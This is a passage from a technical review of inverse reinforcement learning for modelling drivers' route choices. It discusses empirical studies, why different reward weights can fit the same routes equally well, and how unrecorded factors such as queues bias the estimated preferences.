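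*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) compared IRL with a stronger fastest-route rule, which used travel times estimated from historical traffic. The main baseline also included hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Barnes and colleagues trained the IRL model on trips from some days of a two-week period and tested it on trips from the other days.

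The researchers report that route quality improved by 16% for cars and 24% for two-wheelers such as mopeds. They measured quality as the share of predicted routes that exactly matched the one the driver took. For cars worldwide, this share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, about 7 percentage points, or 16% of the original share. For two-wheelers in nine test cities, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. The study did not measure whether the new routes were faster or whether drivers liked them better.

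The results for cars in the nine cities show where the improvement came from:

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| IRL with a weight for each feature | 45.5% |
| IRL with a separate adjustment for each road | 49.3% |
| IRL with a neural network and separate adjustments | 50.3% |

Weights on general features, such as road type, added about 3 points to the hand-tuned baseline. Adjustments to individual roads added more than twice as much, but some of them compensated for errors in the map. One road in Nottingham has a gate that is never closed, but the map listed the road as private and gave it a heavy penalty. The IRL model learned a large bonus for the road, which cancelled the penalty. This bonus improves predictions by correcting a mistake in the map, so it does not reflect drivers' preferences.

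Which model is best also depends on the measure. The version with separate adjustments for each road found the exact route more often than the version with general weights, but on average it gave much lower probabilities to the routes drivers took. The average negative log of the probability, for which lower is better, was 26.7 with the road adjustments and 3.9 with the general weights. A model can get such a high average by giving a minority of trips almost no probability. A navigation app can ignore this problem because it needs only the best route, but a city needs the probabilities to predict how traffic will divide between two bridges.

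Google recorded these trips while its app was giving the drivers directions. A driver who followed the app was at least willing to accept its suggestion, but may not have compared it with other routes. Tran and colleagues caution that because the platform selected these routes, they may not show what people in general prefer.

The choice of test trips also affects how much the models differ in accuracy. Zhao and Liang found that Shanghai taxi drivers took the shortest path on around 80% of trips with fewer than 15 road links, and that all the models predicted those trips about equally well. They therefore kept only longer trips, 24,470 of them, from a small part of the city with 712 road links. On these, their neural network for IRL outperformed recursive logit and two models that choose from a list of five routes. Its lead would have been smaller with the short trips included.

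Even a perfect model of the average driver would get many trips wrong. In an example from Zhao and Liang, taxis made 59 trips between the same two points in Shanghai and took 12 different routes. A model that always predicts the same route between two points can be right only as often as drivers take the most popular one.

### Different drivers, different routes

One way around this limit is to make a separate prediction for each driver. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (Kim, Kang and Sohn, 2026) does this with 131,792 trips in three districts of Seoul. Its neural network estimates the travel time a driver perceives for each road on a given trip, based on the traffic, the departure time, the endpoints, and the driver's speed and acceleration on earlier trips. The model then predicts the route with the lowest total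 perceived time.

The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of road links that the two routes share by the number that appear in either. If two routes have ten links each and share eight, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. The new model averaged 0.666, and the best competitor, a neural network that assigns probabilities to ten candidate routes, averaged 0.533.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Kim and colleagues scored the new model on its single best guess, but for the competitor they averaged the overlap over all ten candidates, weighted by probability. Under that average, a model that gives 60% to the correct route and 40% to one with no roads in common would score only 0.6, even though its best guess is exactly right. They scored recursive logit and Zhao and Liang's model more generously, drawing 30 routes at random from each and counting only the one closest to the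 driver's. These models still scored only 0.422 and 0.445.

Information about the driver contributed little. Without the data on earlier driving, the overlap fell only from 0.666 to 0.660. The data mattered more when drivers took many different routes between the same two endpoints. For those trips, the overlap fell from 0.835 to 0.801 without it. Zhao and Liang had their model learn a separate profile for each of the 50 Shanghai taxis that had made the most trips. They measured error as the number of links they had to add, remove or replace to turn the predicted route into the real one, as a fraction of the real route's length. The profiles reduced this error from 0.245 to 0.223. Driving style may be a poor guide to which roads drivers prefer, and neither study had data on the drivers' ages, incomes or reasons for travelling.

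Kim and colleagues also use the perceived times to explain why drivers take slower routes. One driver took a 13.6-minute route when the fastest would have taken 11.5 minutes. According to the model, the driver thought the chosen route would take 17.7 minutes and the fastest one 25.9. The researchers suggest that the driver overestimated the delay at a freeway ramp prone to traffic jams.

The driver may have misjudged how long the ramp takes, but nobody asked the driver. Training adjusts the perceived times until the chosen route comes out shortest, while keeping them close to observed times where it can. The model could arrive at the same perceived times for a driver who knew exactly how long the ramp took but hated merging. It would predict the detour equally well, but its explanation would be wrong.

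### Good predictions from wrong weights

The Google Maps study compared methods that make different assumptions about how drivers choose routes. One assumes that drivers judge a turn by the best route that continues from it, while maximum-entropy IRL counts every route that continues from it. With the same features and the same kind of neural network, the two were almost equally accurate on millions of test trips, with the first predicting 49.9% of routes exactly and the second 50.1%.

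Snoswell and colleagues likewise note that approximate versions of maximum-entropy IRL often predict new behaviour well enough, even though they recover rewards less accurately.

A model can predict routes accurately even when its weights are wrong, because the errors often cancel out. Suppose that, all over a city, trips by highway take 10 minutes and trips by ordinary streets take 12, and that 73% of drivers take the highway. One analyst concludes that each minute lowers a route's value to drivers by 0.5 and that they have no preference for highways themselves. Another concludes that drivers ignore time and that using the highway raises a route's value by 1. Both models rate the highway 1 unit better and predict that 73% of drivers will take it, so held-back trips from this city can't show which analyst is right, however many there are.

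Now the city closes a bridge, and the diverted traffic slows the highway trip to 14 minutes. The first model predicts that only 27% of drivers will stay on the highway, while the second still predicts 73%. If the city instead charges a $1 highway toll, the analysts must convert dollars into the units of their models. If drivers value their time at $30 an hour, a dollar is worth two minutes, so the first model predicts an even split. The second model gives minutes no weight, so the analysts cannot use a value of time to convert the toll.

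In real cities, some highways are slow and some streets are fast, so researchers would probably notice an error this large, but smaller errors of the same kind are much harder to notice.

Correct weights would not be enough to predict the effects of the closure either, because the 14 minutes depend on how many drivers stay on the highway. If most of them leave, traffic there speeds up and some drivers come back. Tran and colleagues therefore say that when travellers slow one another down, researchers also need a model of how traffic settles after everyone has responded.

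### Tests that could tell the models apart

In their review, Tran and colleagues grade studies by type of evidence. They count success on held-back trips as evidence that a method can predict routes for the same population, road network and kinds of choice. They accept that a method recovers drivers' preferences only if it has been tested against a real change, such as a new toll, or on data for which the true weights are known.

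By this standard, transport researchers have shown that these methods work on very large networks, that rewards can depend on the circumstances of a trip, and that models can work despite gaps in GPS records. The reviewers found much less evidence on how well models predict responses to real changes, distinguish what people want from what they can do, or work on a different road network. They don't claim to have covered every study.

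The reviewers also criticise the usual practice of dividing trips at random, because the same driver, destination and nearby roads can then appear in both the training and the test data. The Seoul study divided its trips this way. The Pittsburgh study pooled its 25 drivers' trips before dividing them, so a driver's regular run to the airport could appear in both sets. The 55,725 turns are much weaker evidence than 55,725 independent choices would be. Google divided its trips by date, so no day appears in both sets, but the same roads do.

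**New destinations.** Zhao and Liang tested their IRL model on destinations that were not in the training trips. With only 100 training trips, it outperformed the older route choice models. A neural network that learned to copy drivers' turns, without estimating a reward, did much worse than the IRL model with 100 or 1,000 trips and caught up only with 10,000. The IRL model had therefore learned more than routes to the training destinations. But the test used the same roads and the same six days in April 2015. If drivers were avoiding a junction because of a queue that was missing from the data, the queue probably affected the test trips too.

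**New cities.** A model that works in a city it was not trained on probably doesn't depend on one city's queues or mapping errors. Barnes and colleagues trained a separate model for each region of the world and found that the models were less accurate outside their own regions. They attribute this to local preferences, but differences in the quality of maps and traffic estimates could have the same effect. Zhao and Liang left new cities to future research.

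Researchers can estimate the weights before a road closes or a toll starts, and then predict the new routes without adjusting the model. Zhao and Liang removed a road link in their model and found the predicted detours plausible, but they had no data from a real closure to compare them with. Kim and colleagues raised the travel time on one stretch of road for three drivers who had all taken the same route. The model predicted that one driver would switch routes when the stretch took 1.5 minutes, another at 6 minutes and the third at 9. The researchers did not observe any of these drivers facing such a delay, so the thresholds are untested.

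A forecast can get the total right and still contain errors, as the BART forecast did, so a forecast for a closed bridge should also correctly predict which drivers switch and which roads they move to.

**Simulated drivers.** Researchers can also simulate drivers with weights they have set themselves and compare the estimates with those weights, as Zimmermann and Frejinger did on a network of 15 routes. But their simulated travellers chose in the way the model assumes, and real drivers may not. A more demanding simulation would include drivers who react to queues missing from the data, or who don't know about the best route, and measure how far the estimates move from the true weights. Tran and colleagues propose simulations with GPS errors and limits on which roads a driver can use, to check whether a model mistakes either for a preference.

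## Why do different preferences fit the same routes equally well?

Suppose an analyst has unlimited trips and flawless GPS records, nothing relevant is missing from the data, and drivers choose exactly as the maximum-entropy model assumes. The analyst would then know the probability of every route between any two points. Different sets of preferences can still produce exactly these probabilities, so recording more trips of the same kind cannot show which set the drivers have.

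The analyst would know even less if drivers never varied their routes. If every driver always took her best route, each trip would show only that no alternative was better. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), a reward that is the same everywhere would then fit any behaviour, because no action is better than another. When 73% of drivers take one route and 27% take another, the split also shows how much better the first route is.

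### Why only ratios of weights have a meaning

Distances in cost need a unit, and the formula for the probability of a route has one built in. It sets the spread of the random part of drivers' choices to 1. If we write the spread as *λ*, the formula becomes

*P*(*r*) = exp(−*C*(*r*)/*λ*) / *Z*

Doubling every weight doubles *C*(*r*). If *λ* doubles too, *C*(*r*)/*λ* stays the same, and so does every probability. If 73% of drivers prefer a 10-minute route to a 12-minute one, a weight of 0.5 per minute with *λ* = 1 fits as well as a weight of 50 per minute with *λ* = 100. The weight of a left turn also becomes 100 times larger, so a left turn is still worth one minute.

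This matters when researchers compare groups of drivers. Suppose 73% of drivers take the faster route in one city, but only 62% do in another. With the spread set to 1 in both cities, the weight of a minute is 0.5 in the first city and 0.25 in the second. Drivers in the second city may care half as much about time, or they may care just as much but have twice as much variation in their other reasons for choosing a route. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing ratios, such as how many minutes drivers would give up to avoid a left turn. The value of time is also a ratio, the weight of an hour divided by the weight of a dollar.

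Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong guess about the spread only multiplies the estimated reward by a positive number, so the estimate still ranks all possible ways of driving correctly.

### What cancels along the way

If each road can have its own cost, even the ratios are uncertain. Take the network with four junctions from the earlier calculation, in which drivers go from A to D. Give each junction an arbitrary number *h*, and change the cost of each road by the number at its end minus the number at its start:

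*c*′(*s*,*t*) = *c*(*s*,*t*) + *h*(*t*) − *h*(*s*)

With *h* = 1 at B, 0.5 at C and 0 at A and D, the costs become:

| Road | Original cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|
| A–D, short road | 2 | 2 |
| A–D, long road | 6 | 6 |
| A–B | 1 | 2 |
| B–D | 2 | 1 |
| B–C | 1.5 | 1 |
| C–D | 1.5 | 1 |

In the original version, drivers dislike the road from B to D twice as much as the road from A to B. In the second version, the reverse is true. But the total dislike is 3 for route A–B–D and 4 for route A–B–C–D in both versions, so the share of drivers taking each route stays the same.

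This works on any network. On a route from A through B and C to D, the changes add up to

*h*(B) − *h*(A) + *h*(C) − *h*(B) + *h*(D) − *h*(C) = *h*(D) − *h*(A)

The values of *h* at the junctions in between cancel, as they do in recursive logit, so only the values at the endpoints matter. If *h*(D) − *h*(A) were 3, *C* would be 3 higher for every route from A to D. Each exp(−*C*) and their sum *Z* would shrink by the same factor, so the probabilities wouldn't change. The same holds for trips between any other two junctions, so adding more origins and destinations to the data doesn't help distinguish between the preferences.

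Computer scientists call this change potential shaping. According to Kang, the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that it is essentially the only ambiguity left in models of this kind once the analyst has fixed the scale. Cao and colleagues show how much it leaves undetermined by counting. If three roads leave a junction, there are three unknown costs. The shares of drivers who take each road must add up to 100%, so the data provide only two independent facts, which leaves one number per junction undetermined.

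Closing roads doesn't help the analyst determine that number. If the city closes the short road from A to D, 70.5% of drivers should take A–B–D under either set of costs, because the remaining roads still lead to the same places and the changes still cancel. The analyst can therefore predict the effect of the closure without knowing which costs are right.

Most models use general features of roads rather than a separate penalty for each road, so shaping causes trouble only if some combination of features adds up to the same total on every route between two points. Net height gain is one such feature. Suppose a driver lives 100 metres above sea level and works at 140 metres. One route climbs 90 metres over a hill and descends 50, while another follows the valley and climbs 40 metres without descending. Both have a net gain of 40 metres, as does every other route, so her routes can't show whether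 she likes gaining height. Total climbing differs between the routes, so a model can learn a weight for it. If the routes are otherwise equal and 73% of drivers take the valley, the hill route's penalty is 1 unit larger, or 0.02 for each of the 50 extra metres of climbing.

Even this weight has two possible explanations, because the hill also has 50 extra metres of descent. Each additional metre up requires an additional metre down when routes share the same endpoints. We can infer from the data that a metre up and a metre down carry a combined penalty of 0.02, but not whether drivers mind the climb or the descent.

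The problem is much larger for models that learn an adjustment for each road, as one version of the Google Maps model does. These adjustments can incorporate any set of numbers assigned to junctions, so a large bonus for one road doesn't necessarily mean that drivers like it, even where the map is correct.

Adversarial IRL, which Zhao and Liang used for taxis in Shanghai, was designed to separate the real reward from the junction numbers. Kang shows that this works only under several conditions. One is that the reward depends on where the driver is and not on what she does there, which a penalty for turning left would violate.

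Economists usually assume that the reward of one action in each situation is known, then calculate the others. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacing the engine, whose price gave the analyst some basis for estimating its reward. On roads, the analyst would have to assume the cost of one road at almost every junction. The model would predict the same routes whatever values the analyst chose, but the calculated costs of the other roads would be right only if the assumed costs were right.

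### Choosing a route and choosing a destination

Shaping changes the cost of all routes between two points by the same amount, so the best route stays the best and the differences in cost between routes stay the same. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove a more general result in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two rewards rank all ways of behaving in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, by a positive scale factor, or by changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same. On a road network, where each turn always leads to the same place, changes of the last kind affect only moves that the map rules out, such as crossing a river where there is no bridge.

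The routes drivers took before a new bridge opened are consistent with any preference for or against using it. A model with general features can still predict whether drivers will use the bridge, but only by assuming that they view a mile on it as they would a mile on similar roads.

Shaping also causes problems when drivers choose their destinations. Suppose a driver at A can run the same errand at B or D. Under the original costs, the lowest-cost route to B costs 1 and the one to D costs 2, so B is more convenient. Under the new costs, both cost 2. The two sets of costs predict the same routes to each place but different numbers of visitors.

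If downtown parking is expensive, for example, drivers going there pay for it whichever route they take, so the price doesn't affect their choice of route. Their routes therefore can't show how much they mind paying, although the price may be why many people shop elsewhere. Taxi records are especially uninformative here because the passenger picks the destination.

Routes also don't fully reveal drivers' preferences about whether to travel at all. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an analyst can't fully recover a reward that may depend on something that changes regardless of what people do, such as the weather, however many groups of people the analyst observes. It may rain on a driver whichever way she turns, so her dislike of driving in the rain lowers the value of all routes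 equally. Her routes can show that she avoids steep streets when it rains, but not how strongly she would have preferred to stay at home.

### Features that move together

Highways are usually both fast and wide. Suppose that in one city, every minute a driver saves by choosing another route comes with exactly one more kilometre of wide road. Let *m* be the weight of a minute and *k* the value to the driver of a kilometre of wide road. If 73% of drivers choose a route that saves two minutes and has two more kilometres of wide road, then

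2*m* + 2*k* = 1

so *m* and *k* add up to 0.5. As in the earlier highway example, time alone and width alone explain the choices equally well. Drivers may even dislike wide roads but put up with them to save time (*m* = 0.7, *k* = −0.2).

Estimation software may still report a single answer. A penalty on the squares of the weights, like the one Ziebart and colleagues used in Pittsburgh, would set *m* and *k* to 0.25 each, because this gives the smallest sum of squares. The equal split comes entirely from the penalty, though it could be mistaken for a finding about drivers.

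Rolland and colleagues show that a reward built from a few features is easier to identify than one that can take any value anywhere. Their theorem assumes that the features are linearly independent, meaning that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. Linear independence is necessary for identifying the features' weights, but it is not sufficient. For example, metres up and metres down are linearly independent because some roads go up and others go down, but only the sum of their weights can be inferred from routes.

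Researchers can infer the weights only from differences in feature totals between routes with the same endpoints. Once the analyst has set the scale, the data determine all the weights if no combination of features has the same total on every route between the same two points. Researchers can check this condition on a map before estimating any weights.

In real cities, speed and width don't match perfectly, but only the exceptions help to separate their effects. Suppose that 9,900 out of 10,000 trips offer the usual choice, and the other 100 offer a choice between a narrow road that saves two minutes and a slower route with two more kilometres of wide road. If drivers split evenly on those 100 trips, the best estimate is that *m* and *k* are both 0.25. However, with only 100 trips, the true share who prefer the narrow road could easily be anywhere between 40% and 60%, so *m* could be anywhere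 between about 0.15 and 0.35. The sum of the two weights is known far more precisely, because it can be estimated from the other 9,900 trips. A model could therefore predict nearly all trips very well even though the weight of a minute, and with it the value of time, was uncertain by a factor of more than two.

The exceptional roads may also be unusual in other ways. A narrow road that is faster than the alternative could be a quiet country lane that drivers take for the view.

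### Drivers who cancel each other out

So far, all drivers have had the same weights. Now suppose half of them seek out highways and half avoid them. Given a highway and an ordinary street that take equally long, the first half choose the highway 73% of the time and the second half 27%. Overall, drivers choose each road half the time, so a model that pools them gives highways a weight of zero. If the analyst sees each driver make this choice only once, the data look exactly as they would if nobody cared about highways.

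Other trips provide a weak clue. When the highway is two minutes faster, drivers who like it take it 88% of the time and those who dislike it 50% of the time, so the overall share is 69%. If nobody cared about highways, 73% would take it. An analyst who trusted the model completely could detect the two groups from this four-point gap. But the gap could also arise because the model's formula doesn't describe drivers exactly.

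Repeated trips by the same drivers are much more informative. Suppose each driver chooses ten times between routes that take equally long. If nobody cares about highways, 11% of drivers will choose the same kind of road at least eight times, compared with 47% in the divided city. Some drivers may repeat themselves out of habit, but the drivers in the divided city are clearly not all indifferent to highways.

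Ziebart and colleagues pooled the Pittsburgh data, but the 25 taxi drivers each made roughly 360 usable trips, enough for such a comparison. Giving each taxi its own profile improved Zhao and Liang's predictions only slightly, so differences between drivers may not matter much for predicting taxi routes.

They matter more for deciding who would lose from a change. Suppose the city closes the highway, leaving only the street, which takes just as long. If the randomness in drivers' choices reflects hidden reasons and a minute has a weight of 0.5, the pooled model implies that each driver loses the equivalent of 1.4 minutes per trip. In fact, drivers who like highways lose 2.6 minutes and those who avoid them lose 0.6.

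### Can a second group of drivers settle the matter?

Comparing two groups of drivers who have the same preferences but face different conditions may make their shared reward easier to determine. Cao and colleagues prove that two groups can be enough to determine the reward, except for a constant added to every step. Their theorem covers people who make choices indefinitely and discount future rewards, multiplying them by a discount factor below 1 for each step of delay. The analyst must know each group's discount factor and how random its choices are. The groups must also have different discount factors or face sufficiently different environments, where the same actions lead to different places.

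The exact condition compares the junction numbers that could stay hidden in each group. Let *γ* and *γ*′ be the two discount factors, and *w* and *w*′ two sets of junction numbers. On roads, the condition concerns the equation

*w*(*s*) − *γw*(*t*) = *w*′(*s*) − *γ*′*w*′(*t*)

for every road from *s* to *t*. The reward is determined if, in every solution, at least one of the two sets has the same number at every junction. If both groups have the same discount factor, any set of numbers solves the equation with *w*′ = *w*, so the condition fails. Closing some roads to one group only removes equations.

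To help tell drivers' preferences apart, a change would have to make the same action lead somewhere else while drivers minded it exactly as much as before. For example, a ferry might start landing at a different pier. Cities rarely make changes like that, and if a city rebuilt a road to end at another junction, drivers would probably mind the road more or less than before.

An example shows why a second discount factor can help. Suppose junction B has the number 10 and all others have 0. For drivers with a discount factor of 0.9, shaping adds 9 to the cost of each road into B and subtracts 10 from the cost of each road out of it. These drivers count the road out of B at 90% of its cost, so the changes cancel (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0). With the same changes, the route through B would cost drivers with a discount factor of 0.8 an extra 9 − 0.8 × 10 = 1, and the analyst would notice that they avoid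 it.

Comparing drivers with different discount factors is of little use for route choice. Drivers have no obvious reason to care less about the last minute of a 12-minute trip than about the first, and standard recursive logit has no discounting. Rolland and colleagues give a simple test for whether two discount factors are enough to identify preferences, and a road network fails it if every turn can have its own cost. For example, we could add 7.2 to the cost of turns onto roads that lead to B, subtract 17 from the cost of turns at B, and add 10 to the cost of the next turn after B. For drivers with a discount factor of 0.9, these changes total 7.2 − 0.9 × 17 + 0.81 × 10 = 0. With a factor of 0.8, they total 7.2 − 0.8 × 17 + 0.64 × 10 = 0, so neither group would change its behaviour.

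Adding the same constant to every step doesn't change the choices of someone who makes choices indefinitely. But on a trip that ends, a fixed penalty per road makes drivers prefer routes with fewer roads, so their choices reveal the constant.

Cao and colleagues describe another case in which one group can be enough. In this case, people stop after a fixed number of steps, wherever they are, and the analyst knows what each stopping place is worth to them. The junction numbers no longer cancel because different routes end at different junctions. This doesn't describe a taxi driver with a passenger, but it comes closer to describing one who cruises for fares until the end of a shift.

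All these results assume that the analyst has the right model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate examine what happens if that model is wrong. By their strictest definition, a model tolerates an error if the estimated reward is still certain to put all ways of behaving in the correct order. The maximum-entropy model tolerates only an error in the level of randomness. A model in which people always choose the best action tolerates no error.

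This standard is strict because ranking even one pair of routes in the wrong order counts as failure. Maximum-entropy IRL can fail the standard when the data come from drivers who judge each turn by the best route that could follow it. Yet in the Google Maps study, a model of such drivers predicted routes almost as well as maximum-entropy IRL did.

However, Skalse and Abate also find that the errors can be very large, even if the assumed discount factor is only slightly wrong. In the example with junction B, a number of 10 had no effect on drivers with a discount factor of 0.9 but changed the cost by 1 for those with a factor of 0.8. A number of 1,000 would still have no effect on the first group but would change the cost by 100 for the second. The data don't limit the size of these hidden numbers, so they don't limit the error either. An estimation method that keeps weights small will usually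 avoid such extremes.

Zhao and Liang's model discounts by 1% per step, so at the start of a trip with 30 road links, it gives a left turn onto the last link only about 75% of its full weight. If real drivers give that turn its full weight, the estimates have to compensate, and could do so by making left turns near the destination look worse than drivers think they are.

### Choosing among the preferences that fit

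Most methods resolve the remaining ambiguity by picking one of the rewards that fit and treating it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping all of them. For each possible decision, they calculate the largest loss it could have under any of the rewards that fit. They then choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss and report that loss.

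They illustrate this with a simulated three-lane road, on which a fictional driver called Alice values three kinds of objects differently. The task is to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39, but the program has only one demonstration and five comparisons that are consistent with her preferences. Among the rewards that fit, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The program reports the midpoint, 0.2, and a maximum error of 0.82. With an arbitrary reward from the same set, the error could have been twice as large, about 1.64. The range also includes zero, so it is unclear which way of steering Alice prefers.

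Without limits on the rewards, junction numbers could make a range like this infinite for questions that depend on those numbers, such as where people will drive. Lazzati and Metelli require each reward to be between 0 and 1. Choosing between existing routes with the same endpoints requires no limits, because with unlimited data all the rewards that fit give the same answer.

An analyst could use this approach in the city where speed and width always go together. Suppose the city plans a narrow road that would save two minutes compared with a route that has two more kilometres of wide road. The new road's advantage is 2*m* − 2*k*, and existing trips show only that *m* and *k* add up to 0.5. If drivers don't dislike saving time or driving on wide roads, neither weight is negative, and the advantage is between −1 and 1. At the midpoint, half of the drivers would use the new road, but the full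 range is 27% to 73%. The city would therefore know before building the road that it can't tell from its route data whether most drivers would use it.

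## What happens when drivers react to something the data leave out?

The ambiguities described in the last section would remain even if the data contained everything drivers responded to. Missing information is a different problem because it can lead the analyst to a single, precise answer that is wrong.

In an earlier example, drivers split evenly between a 10-minute route with two left turns and a 12-minute route with none. The even split implied that a left turn was as bad as an extra minute, which had a weight of 0.5. Now suppose drivers don't mind left turns, but on half the trips a queue adds 4 minutes to the 10-minute route. Drivers see the queue before they choose, but the analyst has no record of it and uses the map's standard travel times.

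| | Route with left turns | Route without | Share taking the route without |
|---|---|---|---|
| No queue (half the trips) | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 27% |
| Queue (half the trips) | 14 minutes | 12 minutes | 73% |
| What the analyst sees | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 50% |

The analyst sees the same even split as before and again concludes that drivers mind a left turn as much as an extra minute of driving. Data from another ten thousand trips would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

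The mistake matters if the city adds a turning lane that removes the queue. Half of the drivers would still avoid the route if they disliked left turns, but 73% would use it if the queue had been the problem.

If a queue lasts all day, drivers who travel on the same day will tend to make similar choices, much as a driver with a strong taste for highways repeats her own. An analyst who sorted the trips in a GPS log by date would notice that something was missing from the data, but still couldn't work out how much drivers dislike left turns. The same pattern would appear if drivers really disliked a left turn as much as an extra minute of driving, and an unrecorded 2-minute delay hit the left-turn route on half the days and the other route on the rest.

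### Noise, confounders and feedback

Some circumstances missing from the data do little harm. Suppose there are no left turns, and an unrecorded broken-down van adds 4 minutes to the 10-minute route on a quarter of trips and to the 12-minute route on another quarter. The share of drivers on the 10-minute route falls from 73% to 67%, so the estimated weight of a minute falls from 0.5 to 0.36. Now suppose drivers do mind left turns, and the same delays affect the two routes in the left-turn example. Drivers still split evenly between the routes, so the estimated weight of a left turn also falls to 0.36. The delays make drivers look more erratic, but the estimates still equate a left turn with one extra minute.

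The queue distorts the estimated weight of a left turn because it occurs only on the route with left turns, which makes it a confounder. The error equals the weight of the missing feature times the average amount of it that accompanies each unit of the recorded feature. The queue adds an average of 2 minutes to a route with two left turns, or one minute per turn. At a weight of 0.5 per minute, the error is 0.5, which is the entire estimated weight of a left turn.

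This suggests replacing the standard travel times with averages that include the queue. That works in the example, where both routes then take 12 minutes on average, so an even split implies that drivers are indifferent to left turns. But the calculation is exact only because the example's numbers are symmetrical. If an 8-minute queue formed on a quarter of trips, the average delay would still be 2 minutes, but only 44% of drivers would take the route without left turns. The analyst would then conclude that drivers like left turns, as if each one saved them about 15 seconds.

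Travel times can also depend on drivers' own choices. Suppose two roads take equally long when traffic divides evenly between them. One has a smoother surface, which the map doesn't record, and drivers would accept 4 extra minutes to use it. Most of them choose it, and the extra traffic slows it until it takes 12 minutes and the other road takes 10. Drivers still prefer the smooth road by the equivalent of 2 minutes, so 73% of them take it. The analyst sees 73% of drivers on the slower road and estimates that each extra minute makes a route *more* attractive by 0.5.

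Taxi drivers like smooth roads for the same reasons as other drivers, who fill those roads and slow them down. Smoothness is therefore linked to travel time, even though 25 taxis are too few to slow a road noticeably themselves. Tran and colleagues warn that this kind of unseen factor makes an estimated value of time unreliable.

They also describe a commuter who may drive around a tolled road because she has to drop a child at school by a certain time. A flexible enough reward function can fit her route too, and the analyst would mistake the detour for a dislike of the toll.

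### What the Pittsburgh researchers added

Ziebart and colleagues included the separate feature for each road segment because they expected their map to miss things that drivers cared about. If drivers avoid a street because it is full of potholes, the weight of that street's own feature can rise while the weights for streets in general stay the same.

A segment feature can account for anything constant about a road, including its average queue. Suppose the queue in the example always forms on one stretch before the turns. The model is right if it gives that stretch a weight of 1 and a left turn a weight of zero. However, it would predict the same split with a weight of 0.5 for each turn and zero for the stretch. Trips that use the stretch without turning left would show which weights are correct.

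Without such trips, the result depends on the researchers' penalty on the squared weights. If the penalty applies equally to all weights, each left turn gets a weight of 0.4 and the stretch gets 0.2. If there are 100 places like this, each with its own stretch of road, the weight of a left turn rises to 0.499, because one large shared weight adds less to the penalty than 100 separate ones. The segment features would then hardly correct the mistake.

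Even with the right segment weights, the model would predict the same even split every day, when the true shares are 27% and 73%.

To account for changes that follow a timetable, the researchers added copies of the features that applied only in the morning rush hour, during the day, in the evening rush hour, in the evening or at night, with further copies for weekdays and weekends. If the queue formed in every rush hour and at no other time, the model would estimate that a left turn is as bad as two extra minutes of driving in the rush hour and makes no difference otherwise. Its predictions would be right, and the analyst could infer from the difference that drivers are probably reacting to traffic. But drivers might be avoiding either the queue or the stress of turning across a busy road, and the estimates would be the same in both cases.

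For irregular events, the researchers collected reports of accidents, congestion and closures from Yahoo's traffic service every 15 minutes. A queue can form and clear between two reports, and a driver looking at the junction sees it before the service reports it. The service can also report queues that drivers don't know about. Suppose it reports every 4-minute queue, but only half the drivers know about the queue when they choose a route. Half of all drivers then avoid the left-turn route when there is a queue, and the analyst concludes that a 4-minute queue bothers drivers only as much as 2 minutes of driving.

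Adding the time features and traffic reports improved turn predictions by about two percentage points, so drivers' choices varied with these circumstances. We can't tell from this improvement how much the data still leave out. Ziebart and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to influences missing from their model's inputs.

With enough vehicles, the GPS records could supply some of the missing information. On days with a queue, 27% of drivers still take the left-turn route, and their logs show that it takes 14 minutes. An analyst with data from thousands of cars could use those logs to estimate how long the route would have taken the drivers who avoided it. With 25 taxis, another cab would rarely be in the same queue at the right time.

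### Treating the noise as hidden reasons

*Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues, 2021) brings the economists' explanation of randomness into IRL. In its model, a driver always takes the best next step given her location, which the analyst can see, and circumstances that only she knows.

The model makes the same assumptions about the hidden terms as recursive logit, including that they are independent of one another. The terms must also average zero, and the circumstances at each new location must not depend on those at the last one. Under these assumptions, and without discounting, the researchers also derive the maximum-entropy formula.

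Because the formula is the same, the same trips lead to the same weights. The analyst in the left-turn example would still estimate that avoiding a turn is worth a minute to drivers, even though the model now allows for things only the driver knows. The queue violates the model's assumptions in two ways. It lowers the value of the left-turn route by 1 unit on average, so the hidden term there doesn't average zero. Queues also tend to occur together, so a driver who finds one road blocked after an accident can expect the next one to be busy too, whereas the model treats queues on different roads as independent.

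Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues tested the method in Fortaleza, a Brazilian city of about 3 million people, with records from 272 roadside sensors that read number plates. The data cover four hours on a Friday in September 2017. The researchers split the records wherever a car went unseen for more than 30 minutes and dropped trips with fewer than six sightings, which left 48,920 trips. Their reward used only two features, the road distance and the average travel time between sensors.

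With distance and time on comparable scales, the estimated weight was 13.67 for time and 0.00008 for distance. The researchers conclude that drivers mainly care about time, which is plausible for a Friday evening. But they had ruled out negative weights in advance. If longer routes in Fortaleza also tend to have wider or smoother roads, the best-fitting weight for distance may have been negative, and the ban on negative weights could explain why the estimate is so close to zero.

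The test was to predict which sensor a car would pass next, without knowing its destination. The model was right 69.6% of the time when it used how often earlier trips from the same origin had ended at each destination. Predictions from a table of how often cars had gone from each sensor to every other sensor were right 74.1% of the time. The table has over 73,000 entries and reflects everything that regularly draws drivers from one place to another, whether or not anyone has measured it. The researchers note that this includes influences other than distance and time, so part of the 4.5-point gap probably comes from features missing from the reward.

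### The missing tail light

A hidden circumstance can also mislead an analyst about what would happen if someone else copied the drivers. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) illustrate this with a program that uses drone footage of highway traffic to learn when a car should accelerate. The human drivers look at the tail light of the car in front, which the footage doesn't show.

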